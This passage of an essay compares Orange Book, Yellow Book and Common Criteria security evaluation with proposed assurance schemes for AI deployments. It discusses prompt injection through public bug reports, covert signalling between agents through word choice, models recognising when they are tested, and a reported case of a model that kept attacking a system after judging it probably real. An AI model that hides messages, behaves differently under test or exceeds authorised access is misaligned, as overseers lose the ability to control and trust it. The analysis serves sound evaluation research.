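| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 | No class suffices | No class suffices (A1 in the rationale) |
| 6 or 7 | No class suffices | No class suffices |

The first two rows have exceptions. At index 0, a machine with no sensitive data needs only C1, and a machine whose users all need to know everything on it has no prescribed minimum. At index 1, the requirement rises to B2 if the data is classified and some users lack even a Confidential clearance, or if the machine holds more than two types of compartmented information.

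The two columns differ in how far the owner can trust the application programs. In a closed environment, the people who write and maintain these programs hold sufficient clearances (at least Secret, if the data is Secret or higher), and strict control of changes keeps malicious code out. Every other environment is open. Neugent and Olson expected most systems to be open.

### Top Secret data and Secret-cleared users

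Neugent and Olson consider a machine that holds Top Secret data without categories and has some users cleared only to Secret. The index is 5 − 3 = 2, so the machine needs class B2.

The Air Force Data Service Center had this mixture. Lipner recounts that in the 1970s Roger Schell persuaded the center that Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell, was good enough for this limited purpose, although it lacked a true reference monitor. Honeywell added labels and mandatory access control. Van Vleck writes in *B2 Security Evaluation* that the center eventually installed six Multics machines, two of which held data at several levels. The National Computer Security Center later gave Multics a B2 rating.

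So the rule required B2, and the system that had been doing the job for years turned out to be B2. This agreement is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because the 1982 draft of the Orange Book had named the Air Force's version of Multics as its example of a B2 system. The drafters therefore already had this machine in mind when they defined the class, and the table may only record what experienced people had found tolerable.

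If the same machine had uncleared users, the index would be 5, and in an open environment not even A1 would be enough. The center marked such cases with an asterisk to show that they were beyond the state of the art in computer security. The owner then had to add guards, vetting or administrative controls, or use the machine for one level of data at a time and wipe it in between. The two Yellow Books, at least in the versions that circulate online, differ on index 5 in a closed environment. The guidance has an asterisk, but the rationale has A1 and cites uncleared users on a Top Secret machine as a case that a closed environment makes possible.

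The asterisks are one of the rule's better features because they kept buyers from assuming that the highest available grade was adequate for the most dangerous use.

The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)* (1988) made the procedure official policy. It kept only the stricter column of classes, the one for open environments. Systems that needed C2 had to have the required features by 1992, while each system that needed a higher class got its own timetable. An agency could use a different method with prior approval. If the required features were too expensive or would disrupt operations, the agency could substitute other safeguards that the official who approved the system judged to give equivalent protection. These exceptions mattered because the upper rows required products that scarcely existed. By 1990, as Lipner reports, only Multics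 and one other general-purpose operating system had completed an evaluation at B2 or above.

Each extra point on the index was also more expensive to meet than the last. In Sandhu's "unofficial view," C1 and C2 are simple enhancements of an existing system, B2 is a major change that breaks many applications, and A1 means designing a new system from scratch.

### What the index left out

Neugent and Olson acknowledge that risk also depends on how critical the mission is, how severe the threat is and how much the owner needs the system to stay available. They left these factors out because only the risk index could be applied uniformly, but they advise owners to consider a higher class if a machine holds a lot of its most sensitive data or has many users with the lowest clearance.

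The definition of a user was broad. It included anyone who received output, or supplied input, that no responsible person had reliably reviewed. Neugent and Olson give the example of a B1 machine with Secret data and Confidential users, which has an index of 1. If the machine prints a report labelled unclassified and somebody forwards it to uncleared people without checking it, those people become indirect users, the index rises to 3, and B1 is no longer enough.

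In 1985, Landwehr and Lubbes, in *Determining Security Requirements for Complex Systems with the Orange Book*, called a draft of the rule too simple for many complex systems. The draft did not distinguish users who could only read a screen from users who could write and run their own programs. Landwehr and Lubbes proposed rating the user's terminal, its connection to the main computer and the functions that the computer offered, then adding up these ratings and combining the total with the gap in clearance.

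Landwehr and Lubbes tested their scheme on an imaginary naval system that tracks ships. It holds Top Secret data in several compartments, and some of its subscribers have only Secret clearances. Under the Yellow Books, the risk index is 7 − 3 = 4, so the computer must be A1 in an open environment, whatever the subscribers can do. Landwehr and Lubbes's scheme requires only B2 if the subscribers have receive-only terminals on a one-way link. With the same data and clearances, the requirement rises to B3 if the navy gives the subscribers personal computers, and to A1 if it also lets them connect over a live network and submit transactions.

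Landwehr and Lubbes conceded that nobody can quantify risk precisely, but thought a coarse estimate was better than ignoring these factors. Unlike the Yellow Books, their scheme also allowed an owner who could not obtain a B2 computer to use a B1 computer instead and restrict what users did.

### Basic, substantial and high in EU law

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 also ties assurance to risk, but without any arithmetic. It defines three levels, and a product's level should match the risk of its intended use, in terms of the probability and impact of an incident. "Basic" is meant to minimise known basic risks, and a certification scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products at this level. "Substantial" also covers attacks by people with limited skills and resources. "High" covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, and the evaluation must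 include penetration testing.

The EUCC, the first certification scheme under the Act, uses the Common Criteria and offers only the upper two levels. The two differ in a single requirement, the grade of the search for weaknesses (AVA_VAN). A certificate with AVA_VAN 1 or 2 is "substantial", and one with AVA_VAN 3, 4 or 5 is "high". Halden's EAL4 firewall would be "high", since EAL4 includes AVA_VAN 3, while an EAL3 firewall would be "substantial".

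This requirement is a sensible choice because AVA_VAN is the part of an evaluation most closely related to the attacker. But the labels match the Act's descriptions only loosely. At AVA_VAN 3, the evaluator tests resistance to an attacker of "enhanced-basic" potential, which is two steps below the top of the Common Criteria's scale of attackers and some way short of the Act's description of "high". A buyer worried about a foreign intelligence service needs to check the AVA_VAN level as well as the label.

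The Act also gives the vendor more say in choosing the level. A Yellow Book calculation was based on the actual users and data at one site. A vendor applying for an EUCC certificate usually chooses the level for a typical use, unless another law requires a particular one. The hospital or ministry that buys the product then has to work out whether its own use is riskier than the one the vendor assumed.

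### A rule for AI deployments

An equivalent rule for AI would need at least four inputs. The first is the model's most dangerous ability, which would replace the most sensitive data. The second is the least-vetted person who can use the model, who would replace the least-cleared user. The third is what the system controls, for which Landwehr and Lubbes's ratings of user functions are a precedent. The fourth is whether the developer has published the weights. Current proposals mostly attach levels to something broader than one deployment. Brundage and co-authors recommend AI Assurance Levels for developers, and the EU AI Act's high-risk categories cover whole types of use.

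The rule below is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and no regulator or developer uses it.

- Dangerous ability (D) is 1 if the model is below every capability threshold, 3 if it is past a first threshold such as OpenAI's High, and 5 if it is past a second such as Critical.
- Control (T) is 0 if the model only produces text, 1 if it runs code in a sealed-off environment, and 2 if it acts on outside systems without a person approving each step.
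- Vetting (V) is 0 if anybody can sign up, 1 if the provider knows who its customers are, 2 if it has checked the organisations they work for, and 3 if it has checked each user individually and logs what they do.

The index is D + T − V, or 0 if that is negative. At 0 or 1, the developer's own report on its safeguards is enough. At 2 or 3, outside reviewers must examine the evidence and repeat the main tests. At 4 or 5, outside evaluators must spend months attacking the safeguards with full access to the system. At 6 or 7, no level of assurance is enough, and the provider has to restrict access, remove tools or withhold the model.

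Suppose two companies deploy the same model, which is past the first threshold in cybersecurity. One of them, Halden, uses it to review firewall code. Twelve engineers have access, Halden has checked each of them and logs their sessions, and the model only writes comments. This deployment's index is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0, so it needs only the developer's report. The other company offers a free coding assistant to anyone with an email address, and the assistant runs commands on outside machines without approval. Its index is 3 + 2 − 0 = 5, so it needs the most demanding evaluation on the scale.

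Now suppose Halden lets the model install fixes directly on customers' firewalls, which raises the index to 2. Halden then connects the model to its public bug-report form so that the model can start repairs sooner. Anybody can now hide instructions in a bug report, and the model may follow them. The people who write these reports are users under the Yellow Books' definition because they supply input that nobody reviews. V falls to 0 and the index rises to 5, the same as for the free assistant, although the model has not changed and only twelve people have an account.

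Publishing the weights would set V to 0 and T to 2, since anyone could download the model and connect it to any tool. The index for this model would again be 5, but months of testing the safeguards would be wasted, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The rule would have to treat public weights as a special case and assign the top row to every such model that is past the first threshold. For public-weight models below that threshold, evaluators would do better to test the claim that D is low.

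Adding up the ratings is a weak point. Landwehr and Lubbes could add theirs because they had defined roughly independent factors with steps of roughly equal size. In AI, ability and control are not independent. A model that cannot break into a server from a text description might manage it with a debugger and a hundred attempts, so testers would have to measure D with the tools the model would have in deployment.

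Subtracting V also makes sense only for misuse, because vetting users does very little to stop a model from causing harm that nobody asked for. The Yellow Books treated an application as trustworthy partly because cleared people had written it. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so clearing the staff who trained it would give much less reassurance, and a cautious regulator would treat every deployment as an open environment.

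### Can a capability threshold replace a classification?

The Yellow Books' subtraction worked because authorized officials had already set both numbers by classifying the document and granting the user a clearance. No such authority rates AI models, and estimates of what a model could help people do are very uncertain. A critic could fairly say that the illustration only presents guesses as if they were calculations.

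One reply is that capability thresholds can take the place of classifications. Once a developer has declared a model High, that rating gives the rule the number it needs. Classifications were also forecasts, since an official who marked a document Secret was predicting that its disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause serious damage. Clearances were no more exact. Neugent and Olson assume that identical clearances are equivalent even though the amount of investigation behind them varied. The officials provided a number that everybody had to use, and a threshold can do the same.

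The reply is right about definiteness, but it does not address who sets the number. The officials who classified documents were not selling the computers that would store them, whereas an AI developer rates its own model. Under a rule like this one, a lower rating would mean a cheaper evaluation and a larger market for the developer. Someone independent would therefore need to check D before it was used to decide how much independent checking the safeguards need.

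Uncertainty about D also matters much more for some deployments than for others. If the model might be past the second threshold instead of the first, D could be 3 or 5. Halden's original deployment would then have an index of 0 or 2, and a review of the evidence would be enough in either case. The free assistant would have an index of 5 or 7, and it would be unclear whether it needed a very thorough evaluation or should not be available at all. A company that cannot settle what its model can do can still make that uncertainty matter less by restricting who uses the model and what it controls.

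For the remaining cases, the Defense Department's treatment of printed output offers a precedent. If a machine could not be trusted to label its output correctly, every page carried the marking of the most sensitive data on the machine until a responsible person had read it and determined its true level. A regulator could likewise give a model the highest rating that the evidence leaves plausible, and lower it when independent tests justify doing so. Developers of harmless models would pay for some unnecessary testing, which would burden small companies most. If the regulator instead used the developer's best estimate, the public would bear the risk of that estimate being too low.

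## Who defines what is evaluated

A required assurance level sets how thoroughly evaluators must examine a system, but not what they examine or what counts as a pass. Whoever decides these has a good deal of control over the result. The Orange Book gave that control to government evaluators, and the Common Criteria gave much of it to vendors. The US scheme has since given it to the people who write shared profiles.

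### Government evaluators and fixed criteria

The Orange Book set the same criteria for every vendor, and the government's evaluators decided what those criteria meant. The public draft of May 1982 gave examples of systems that should fit each class, including IBM's RACF, but the drafters then removed the examples. According to Lipner, this forced or enabled the evaluation teams to interpret the text without reference to real systems.

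RACF's C1 rating was the first surprise, although Lipner thinks IBM could have predicted it from the published text. Later disputes concerned terms that the text left unclear. Class C2 required access control over "named objects", such as files and programs. The drafters had worked together for years and knew what they meant by the phrase, but the evaluators and vendors who had to apply it lacked that shared background. One question was whether the channels through which running programs pass messages to one another were named objects. If they were, the vendor had to add access checks and audit records to all of them. Other questions were whether a C2 system could contain any objects without such controls, and how far the login and auditing rules applied to machine-room operators, who already had physical access to the tapes and printouts.

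Starting in 1985, evaluators and vendors argued over these points in an online forum, which had more than 2,500 entries by 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", a definition that engineers could not design a product to meet.

The evaluators also wanted more documentation than the criteria seemed to require. At C2 and B1, the Orange Book required little design documentation, mainly an account of the developer's approach to protection and a description of the interfaces between modules. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were insisting on full design documents at these classes too, because they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to judge them. This was reasonable, since they had to vouch for unfamiliar operating systems, but it led vendors to hire people to write documents for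 the evaluators that the vendors' own programmers did not use.

Unusual designs caused particular trouble. A former vendor employee told Lipner about a distributed system with an unorthodox way of controlling access. The evaluators made the company build a tool that reported access rights in a form they could follow. They also required a separate trusted computing base on a computer used only for administration, even though no untrusted program or user could attack it. In the employee's view, evaluators "made up" an interpretation whenever a product did not work as they expected. The center eventually set up a formal process for interpretations, which vendors found opaque and one-sided. Much of this testimony comes from vendors, who had reasons to complain, but the forum entries were written at the time and include the evaluators' own words.

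### The vendor's own security target

Under the Common Criteria, a vendor may write its own security target, so a laboratory can assess an unorthodox product against requirements that suit it. The drawback is that the vendor then decides what is evaluated. Patel points out that in an evaluation graded by EAL, the vendor also writes the test plan, and the evaluators measure the plan's coverage against the vendor's own description of the product's functions.

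Patel sorts the ways in which evaluations go wrong into nine classes, roughly in the order in which evaluators meet them:

| Failure class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope of the security target | The vendor draws the boundary in the wrong place |
| Conformance to a profile | The product lacks something that the profile requires |
| Coverage of requirements | The product behaves differently from what the security target states |
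| Assurance evidence | Documents do not explain how the product works, or test records do not show why a test came out as it did |
| Cryptography | The vendor makes exact claims about libraries and chips that other companies built |
| Functional testing | Evaluators test some behaviour thinly because the product makes it hard to reach |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for an all-out attack |
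| Operational guidance | The manual does not lead to the evaluated configuration, or a restart undoes it |
| Changes after certification | Updates and new settings take the product away from what the evaluators examined |

Patel thinks product teams could prevent seven of these failures. The other two, vulnerability analysis and later changes, come from how the Common Criteria works. The classification is based on published documents and one evaluator's experience at a single US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and Patel makes no claim about how common each failure is.

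Scope is set first because the rest of the evaluation depends on it. If the boundary is too wide, it includes components for which the vendor cannot produce evidence, and the evaluation stalls. Halden avoided this by leaving the virtual private network out of its firewall's target, but this made the boundary too narrow, because customers rely on that function. A vendor can also leave a security function to the operational environment, as Halden did with password checking, which turns what would have been a claim into an assumption that nobody tests. Patel accepts that each of these delegations may be reasonable, but says that enough of them "hollow the evaluation out".

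When a vendor drafts the boundary of an evaluation, its marketing department often wants to certify as much as possible, while a consultant may look for the smallest claim that will earn a certificate. Neither starts by asking whether the company can produce evidence for everything inside the boundary. Certifiers work from the vendor's draft, though they sometimes object to it. The revision history of one Canadian security target records that the vendor expanded the boundary in response to their comments. In the security target for a Red Hat server product, the boundary was both expanded and narrowed during the evaluation.

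### One profile for every product in a category

The US scheme took most of this choice away from vendors. Under its rule of exact conformance, a security target must match the requirements in the protection profile for its category exactly, and the vendor may choose only among options that the profile offers. The scheme also dropped EALs, so every product in a category undergoes the same examination. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) explains that European profiles, by contrast, come with assurance levels that customers can select according to need. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria added exact conformance to the international standard.

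The main reason for the change was consistency. Ferreira and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked with either the Common Criteria or DO-178C, the standard for aviation software. One interviewee who had taken part in the change said that reviewing source code was slow, expensive and risky for vendors, and still gave too little confidence because there was "no sense of consistency". The wording of the older requirements helps to explain the inconsistency. For instance, an evaluator had to determine that a design was an "accurate and complete instantiation" of all the security requirements. Two competent people can easily disagree about that, but are much less likely to disagree about whether a firewall refuses an outdated protocol. In 2014 the US scheme went further and announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been the core of the Orange Book, were not worth their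 cost. According to Lipner, it would limit itself to tightly specified tests of particular features.

A profile for a whole category fits the typical product best. Patel describes profiles that assume a self-contained appliance when the product is software that depends on its host computer, a mismatch that rewording the security target cannot fix. The tests also check one requirement at a time, so everyone can miss problems in how features interact. A device may resume old encrypted sessions correctly and check for revoked certificates correctly, yet fail to notice that a certificate was revoked between sessions. There is also no higher level for a buyer with an unusually dangerous use to request.

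Exact conformance did not end the need for interpretation either. When a product already on the market lacked the local storage for audit records that its profile required, the US scheme had to issue a formal decision. Unlike in the 1980s, vendors can look up such decisions. Ferreira and colleagues treat "standard rigidity", or how much freedom vendors and evaluators have to meet an objective in some other way, as a choice that the designers of any certification scheme must make. The Orange Book's feature requirements were rigid but vaguely worded, and both problems hurt vendors.

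### Model, system or company

With AI, it is less obvious what the target should be. It could be the *model*, meaning the trained weights. It could be the *system*, meaning the model plus the instructions, filters, tools and settings it runs with. Or it could be the *organisation* that builds and operates these systems, including its unreleased models, its computers and how it makes decisions.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should treat the company as the most important unit. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part and somebody takes the finding for a verdict on the whole. They describe four:

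- **Portfolio blindness:** the auditor examines the flagship product while the company also runs riskier ones, such as research models or internal tools with wider permissions.
- **Configuration drift:** the model stays the same, but the company relaxes a filter or switches on a new tool after the audit.
- **Non-compositional safety:** a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does harm once other software lets it chain many actions together. The reverse also happens, when strong controls keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.
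- **Boundary mismatch:** the company defends its public service well but leaves the weights poorly guarded against theft.

Evaluators of trusted systems would recognise configuration drift, where the system in use no longer matches the one evaluated, which is why a Common Criteria certificate specifies an exact version and settings. Portfolio blindness, where an evaluation ignores the developer's other systems, matters more for AI than it did for trusted systems. A company that buys a firewall has little reason to care about the manufacturer's unreleased products, whereas an AI developer's unreleased models can harm people who are not its customers.

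Auditing a whole company produces vaguer claims than auditing a system. Evaluators can test whether a system refuses certain requests, but whether a company manages its risks well is a matter of judgement, open to the kind of dispute that filled the Orange Book forum. Someone choosing between two coding agents also needs to know about the agents themselves. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may examine one part of a company, provided that the report relates its conclusions to the whole.

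Higher AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover more of the company. An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks and concerns one system, and any conclusions about the company's procedures apply only to their use for that system. A typical finding might be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditors also look at company practices more broadly, and at AAL-3 they may examine anything the company does. In the Common Criteria, a higher Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) means a deeper examination within the boundary set by the security target. A high AAL therefore rules out some of the narrow scoping that a high EAL permits.

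### Who writes the criteria for AI?

Developers still largely write the criteria by which others judge them. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies with recent laws and codes across four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They found that company policies fully covered only information security. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covered the first three risks and partly covered social harms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly covered misuse and unintended behaviour but did not cover social harms.

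Evaluators need much more than the name of a risk before they can test for it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have devised their own tests and found problems that developers fixed before release. Independent evaluators have begun to set their own working terms. The AEF-1 standard, which the AI Evaluator Forum recommends as a basis for contracts, lets evaluators choose their metrics and decide what counts as success, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. In Europe, standards bodies are writing harmonised standards to support the AI Act. But Brundage and colleagues conclude that there are not yet any generally accepted audit criteria with enough detail. AI evaluators therefore have the discretion that the Orange Book teams had, but much less agreed text to interpret.

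Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing while governments set minimum requirements and oversee them. They argue that governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and to keep up with the technology, and that it is unwise to concentrate power over AI oversight in one institution. But private auditors may also struggle to keep up. An aviation developer interviewed by Ferreira and colleagues said that evaluators found it very difficult to keep track of the industry because they took no part in development, and that developers often had to teach them about newer design methods. Evaluators in aviation include private companies as well as public agencies, so independence may lead to some loss of knowledge whoever employs the evaluator.

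### A security target for a coding agent

The fictional company Orrin sells Mason, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands without asking a person to approve each one. The commands run in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. A misuse classifier, which is a separate and smaller model, screens what users ask for and what Mason produces. Cut down to its essentials, Orrin's security target might look like this:

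| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | Mason 3.1: one fixed version of the model, its standing instructions, the program that carries out its commands, the sandbox, the misuse classifier and the session log |
| Outside the boundary | The customer's code, the login service and the cloud provider's hardware |
| Evaluated configuration | Default settings, with no extra tools |
| Assumptions | The login service identifies users correctly. The hardware keeps customers' data apart. An engineer reads every change before it goes into use. |
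| Threats | A user asks for malicious software. An outsider hides instructions in a file that the agent will read. The agent strays from its task and reaches systems that nobody authorised it to touch. |
| Network claim | No command can reach any outside address except those on a fixed list of software libraries |
| Misuse claim | The classifier stops at least 95% of requests for malicious software, in a set that the evaluators write and keep secret |
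| Logging claim | The log records every command, and neither the user nor the agent can alter it |

The network claim is the strongest of the three because evaluators can test it without predicting what the model will do. They can type the worst commands they can think of into the sandbox and see whether anything gets out. The trusted computing base relied on the same reasoning. The misuse claim is weaker because the classifier is itself a learned model, and Patel notes that testers have no list of behaviours to work through for such components. A classifier that scores 95% on one laboratory's set of requests might score 80% on another's.

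Some customers ask to run Mason on their own computers. Orrin agrees, moves the sandbox outside the boundary and adds an assumption that the customer's environment blocks unauthorised connections. The security target no longer includes the network claim. The laboratory checks that the manual tells customers to provide a sandbox, but it cannot know whether any do.

A year later Orrin starts buying its misuse classifier from another firm, which will not share the design. Orrin cannot produce evidence for the classifier, so it moves it outside the evaluation boundary as well and assumes that it works, which leaves only the logging claim to evaluate. Orrin could have the log examined to EAL6. A buyer would then have excellent grounds for expecting the log to record an attack accurately, but nothing in the certified product would prevent the attack.

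Orrin had a sensible reason for each step and hid nothing, since the published security target lists both assumptions. But the certificate carries the name Mason, and a buyer who reads only the certificate can't tell the full version from the empty one.

A shared profile for coding agents could prevent this. It could require the sandbox and the classifier to be inside the boundary, or require a separate certificate for whatever product supplies them. Agents that run unprotected on a programmer's laptop would then get no certificate, which seems right if the profile is about keeping an agent under control. The profile would not have to prescribe the requests used to test the classifier. Evaluators could write new ones each time, which would make scores harder to compare but would also make it harder for Orrin to train for the test. For AI, the case for exact conformance is therefore stronger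 for boundaries and threats than for tests.

### Harm before release

Even the full version of Mason's security target does not cover anything Orrin does with the agent before selling it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the company had expected the test environments to be isolated, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, left them connected to the internet. The test instructions said the models had no internet access. The earliest incident dated from April, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that neither it nor Irregular knew about the faulty configuration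 until July, when Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI.

No certificate for a released Claude product would have covered these events. The machines that ran the tests were not part of any product, and one of the three models was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In a security target, the isolation of the test network would be an assumption about the operational environment, and in this case the assumption was false.

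Anthropic, interpreting its own tests, described the incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to an alignment failure, because the models had received wrong information about where they were. Help Net Security also reports that in one of the three cases a model kept attacking after it had concluded that the target was probably real. An evaluator would want to examine both the model's behaviour and the company's procedures, because an evaluation target that included only one would explain only part of what happened.

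The Common Criteria covers the developer's premises from EAL3 upwards, but only to prevent tampering with the product or theft of its design. Under an AI scheme, auditors would also have to check whether the product could get out and harm somebody else. An AAL-1 audit would probably not have included that check, since it concerns one system and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. More thorough auditors might have asked how the tests were isolated and still been given a wrong answer in good faith. They would have had to inspect the partner's network, which an audit of Anthropic alone would have excluded. Anthropic has since promised stricter checks on infrastructure that outside partners run, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Auditors who took that statement literally would treat a contractor's test machines as part of the organisation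 they were auditing.

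## What evidence the highest levels require

The highest grades, the Orange Book's class A1 and the Common Criteria's EAL7, require the developer to pass tests and also to argue, partly in mathematics, that the design cannot violate its security policy. Honeywell did this in the 1980s for a computer called SCOMP, but nobody has done it for a large language model.

### What A1 and EAL7 ask for

Counting what B3 already required, class A1 asked a developer for five things:

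- **A formal policy model.** The developer states the security policy in mathematics and proves that the model is consistent and sufficient to support the policy.
- **A formal top-level specification.** This describes every function that the trusted computing base offers, with its effects, error messages and exceptions.
- **An argument that links the two to the code.** The developer shows that the specification obeys the model, by proof where tools exist, and then matches each part of the specification to a part of the code. This last step may be informal.
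- **A covert channel analysis.** The developer uses formal methods to search for covert channels and works out how fast each one could carry data.
- **A design simple enough to analyse.** Engineers keep everything that protection does not need out of the trusted computing base.

A covert channel can arise from a feature as ordinary as file locking. Suppose a Top Secret program and an uncleared user share an unclassified file. The access rules let the program read the file but not write to it, so it can't pass information down by writing. But a typical operating system won't let one user change a file while another is reading it. The program can therefore signal a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone, and the uncleared user receives the message by trying to write and noting whether the system refuses. Closing every such channel would have slowed systems badly for legitimate users,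 so A1 let developers leave some open if they could justify doing so.

EAL7 requires much the same evidence. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2020) compares the levels and shows that EAL7 requires formal treatment of the requirements, specification and design, but only informal treatment of the implementation. Neither scheme requires a proof about the code.

### How SCOMP earned its rating

*Analysis of a Kernel Verification* (Benzel, 1984) describes SCOMP as the first commercially available operating system with a formal verification, and the first system that the Computer Security Center evaluated against A1's formal requirements. Its kernel was roughly 10,000 lines of Pascal. *Trusted software verification* (Benzel and Tavilla, 1985) reports that the kernel was verified with the Hierarchical Development Methodology, from the research institute SRI International. Engineers who use it write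 the specification in a formal language. A tool then finds where one variable in the specification can influence another, so that the engineers can try to prove that no information flows from a higher security level to a lower one. The tools were slow and could not process all of a complex specification, so people did much of the work by hand.

The kernel was only about half of the code a buyer had to trust. About 10,000 more lines, written in C, did security-related work outside it. Systems of this kind need some programs that the ordinary rules would block. A print manager, for example, has to read Top Secret files and also send Unclassified ones to the right printer, which the ban on writing to a lower level forbids. Schaefer recalls that nobody could directly verify such programs against the rules on information flow, because even a correct one could serve as a covert channel. Benzel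 and Tavilla note that researchers knew much less about verifying this software than about verifying kernels.

SCOMP still received A1, the highest rating. Padilla and Benzel (1985) report in *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* that evaluators tested the system extensively and Honeywell corrected every implementation flaw they found, but that even at this level the center did not guarantee that there were no others.

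Some specialists thought even this was too strong a claim. In 1985 Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called proofs about designs alone a "travesty of mathematical proof". They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another independently wrote the specification. Peter Neumann of SRI disagreed, arguing that a proof about code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that trying to prove a design is useful mainly because it exposes flaws.

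Experience gave both sides some support. In early projects at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, programmers changed the code without updating the specification, and the mathematicians ended up deriving their formal specification from the finished code. The company later trained the two groups together and had the mathematicians check the programmers' work, which uncovered problems early.

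### The same demands on a learned model

A language model's weights and the fairly short program that runs them define exactly how likely each output is for any input. In that narrow sense, the model is more precisely defined than SCOMP was. But A1 calls for a shorter, more abstract description of what the system is supposed to do, so that someone can check the details against it, and nobody has such a description of a language model.

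The first difficulty is stating the policy formally. Honeywell could express SCOMP's policy as a set of comparisons because officials had labelled the files and cleared the users. Nobody labels the requests that people type into a model. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may use identical words to ask how a virus enters human cells. Developers write long documents about which requests a model should answer, but nobody knows how to turn them into a condition that a theorem prover could check.

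Matching a specification to the implementation fails for a different reason. Training adjusted the weights together, without a programmer writing a module for each requirement. An evaluator therefore can't point to the weights that carry out a given line of the specification, such as one about refusing dangerous requests. Interpretability researchers try to recover some structure after training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

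Even a complete account of this kind would be a specification derived from the finished product, like the ones at the System Development Corporation. It could show what the model does, but to show that the model does what its developer intended, someone would also have to write down that intention precisely.

Size alone prevents large AI models from meeting the simplicity requirement. SCOMP's evaluators had to understand about 20,000 lines of code, whereas the largest models with public weights have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and no one can identify which of them are irrelevant to safety and exclude them from the evaluation.

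Covert channel analysis partly applies to AI systems. Evaluators can list the files, caches and network connections that two AI agents share, and estimate how much information each could carry. The text that agents are supposed to exchange is harder to analyze. A model that chooses between "start" and "begin" can signal one bit, and a page of prose contains dozens of such choices. Evaluators could estimate the capacity of this channel, but they would have trouble justifying the estimate.

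### What testing alone can establish

If evaluators can't reason from a design, they have to rely mainly on trials. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of requests, and evaluators draw n requests independently from the same mix that the system will meet in use. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

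(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure support the claim that the system fails on fewer than about 0.3% of requests. To support a bound of one in a million, evaluators need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. A service that answers 100 million requests a day could meet this bound and still fail about 100 times a day.

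Asking three million short questions is practical because software can ask and mark them. Three million hour-long tasks would take 1,000 copies of a coding agent, running continuously, about four months. If the marking software misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Many industrial safety standards use Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) to match safety measures to risk. At the highest level, SIL 4, the target is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000 (Adler and Klaes, 2022, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*). Adler and Klaes report that learned models for common classification tasks generally misclassify between one case in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. The lowest error rate in that range is ten times the highest failure rate SIL 4 allows.

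Adler and Klaes also identify a problem that the improvement in models since 2022 does not solve. The standards apply their numerical targets only to random hardware faults. For software, they list measures to take at each level but do not state how effective those measures must be, so there is no benchmark for judging an equivalent list for machine learning.

The 3/n calculation also depends on how evaluators choose their trials, but an attacker does not choose requests at random. Suppose one request in a billion gets past the misuse classifier on Orrin's coding agent, Mason. Three million random trials have about a 0.3% chance of including such a request. An attacker who finds one by searching can use it repeatedly and post it online, and the classifier may then fail almost every time someone uses it.

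A change of use causes a similar problem even without an attacker. Trials on English requests about websites provide little evidence of how Mason will behave once customers start using it in Portuguese on hospital equipment. Trials may also depend on one another. If evaluators produce their three million requests by rewording 1,000 scenarios, those requests may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials, which puts the bound back near 0.3%.

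Even a well-chosen sample can bound only the kind of failure that evaluators counted. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies and governments describe AI evaluations as if they were technical standards, which normally rest on expert consensus and often on approval by a recognised body. The comparison lends authority to measurements that may lack both consensus and approval. They use the example of GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam, because being able to pass the exam is different from doing a lawyer's work.

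### Models that recognise tests

Trials are informative only if the model behaves under test as it does in use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that if given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents than on chats, which is a problem because evaluators worry most about agents.

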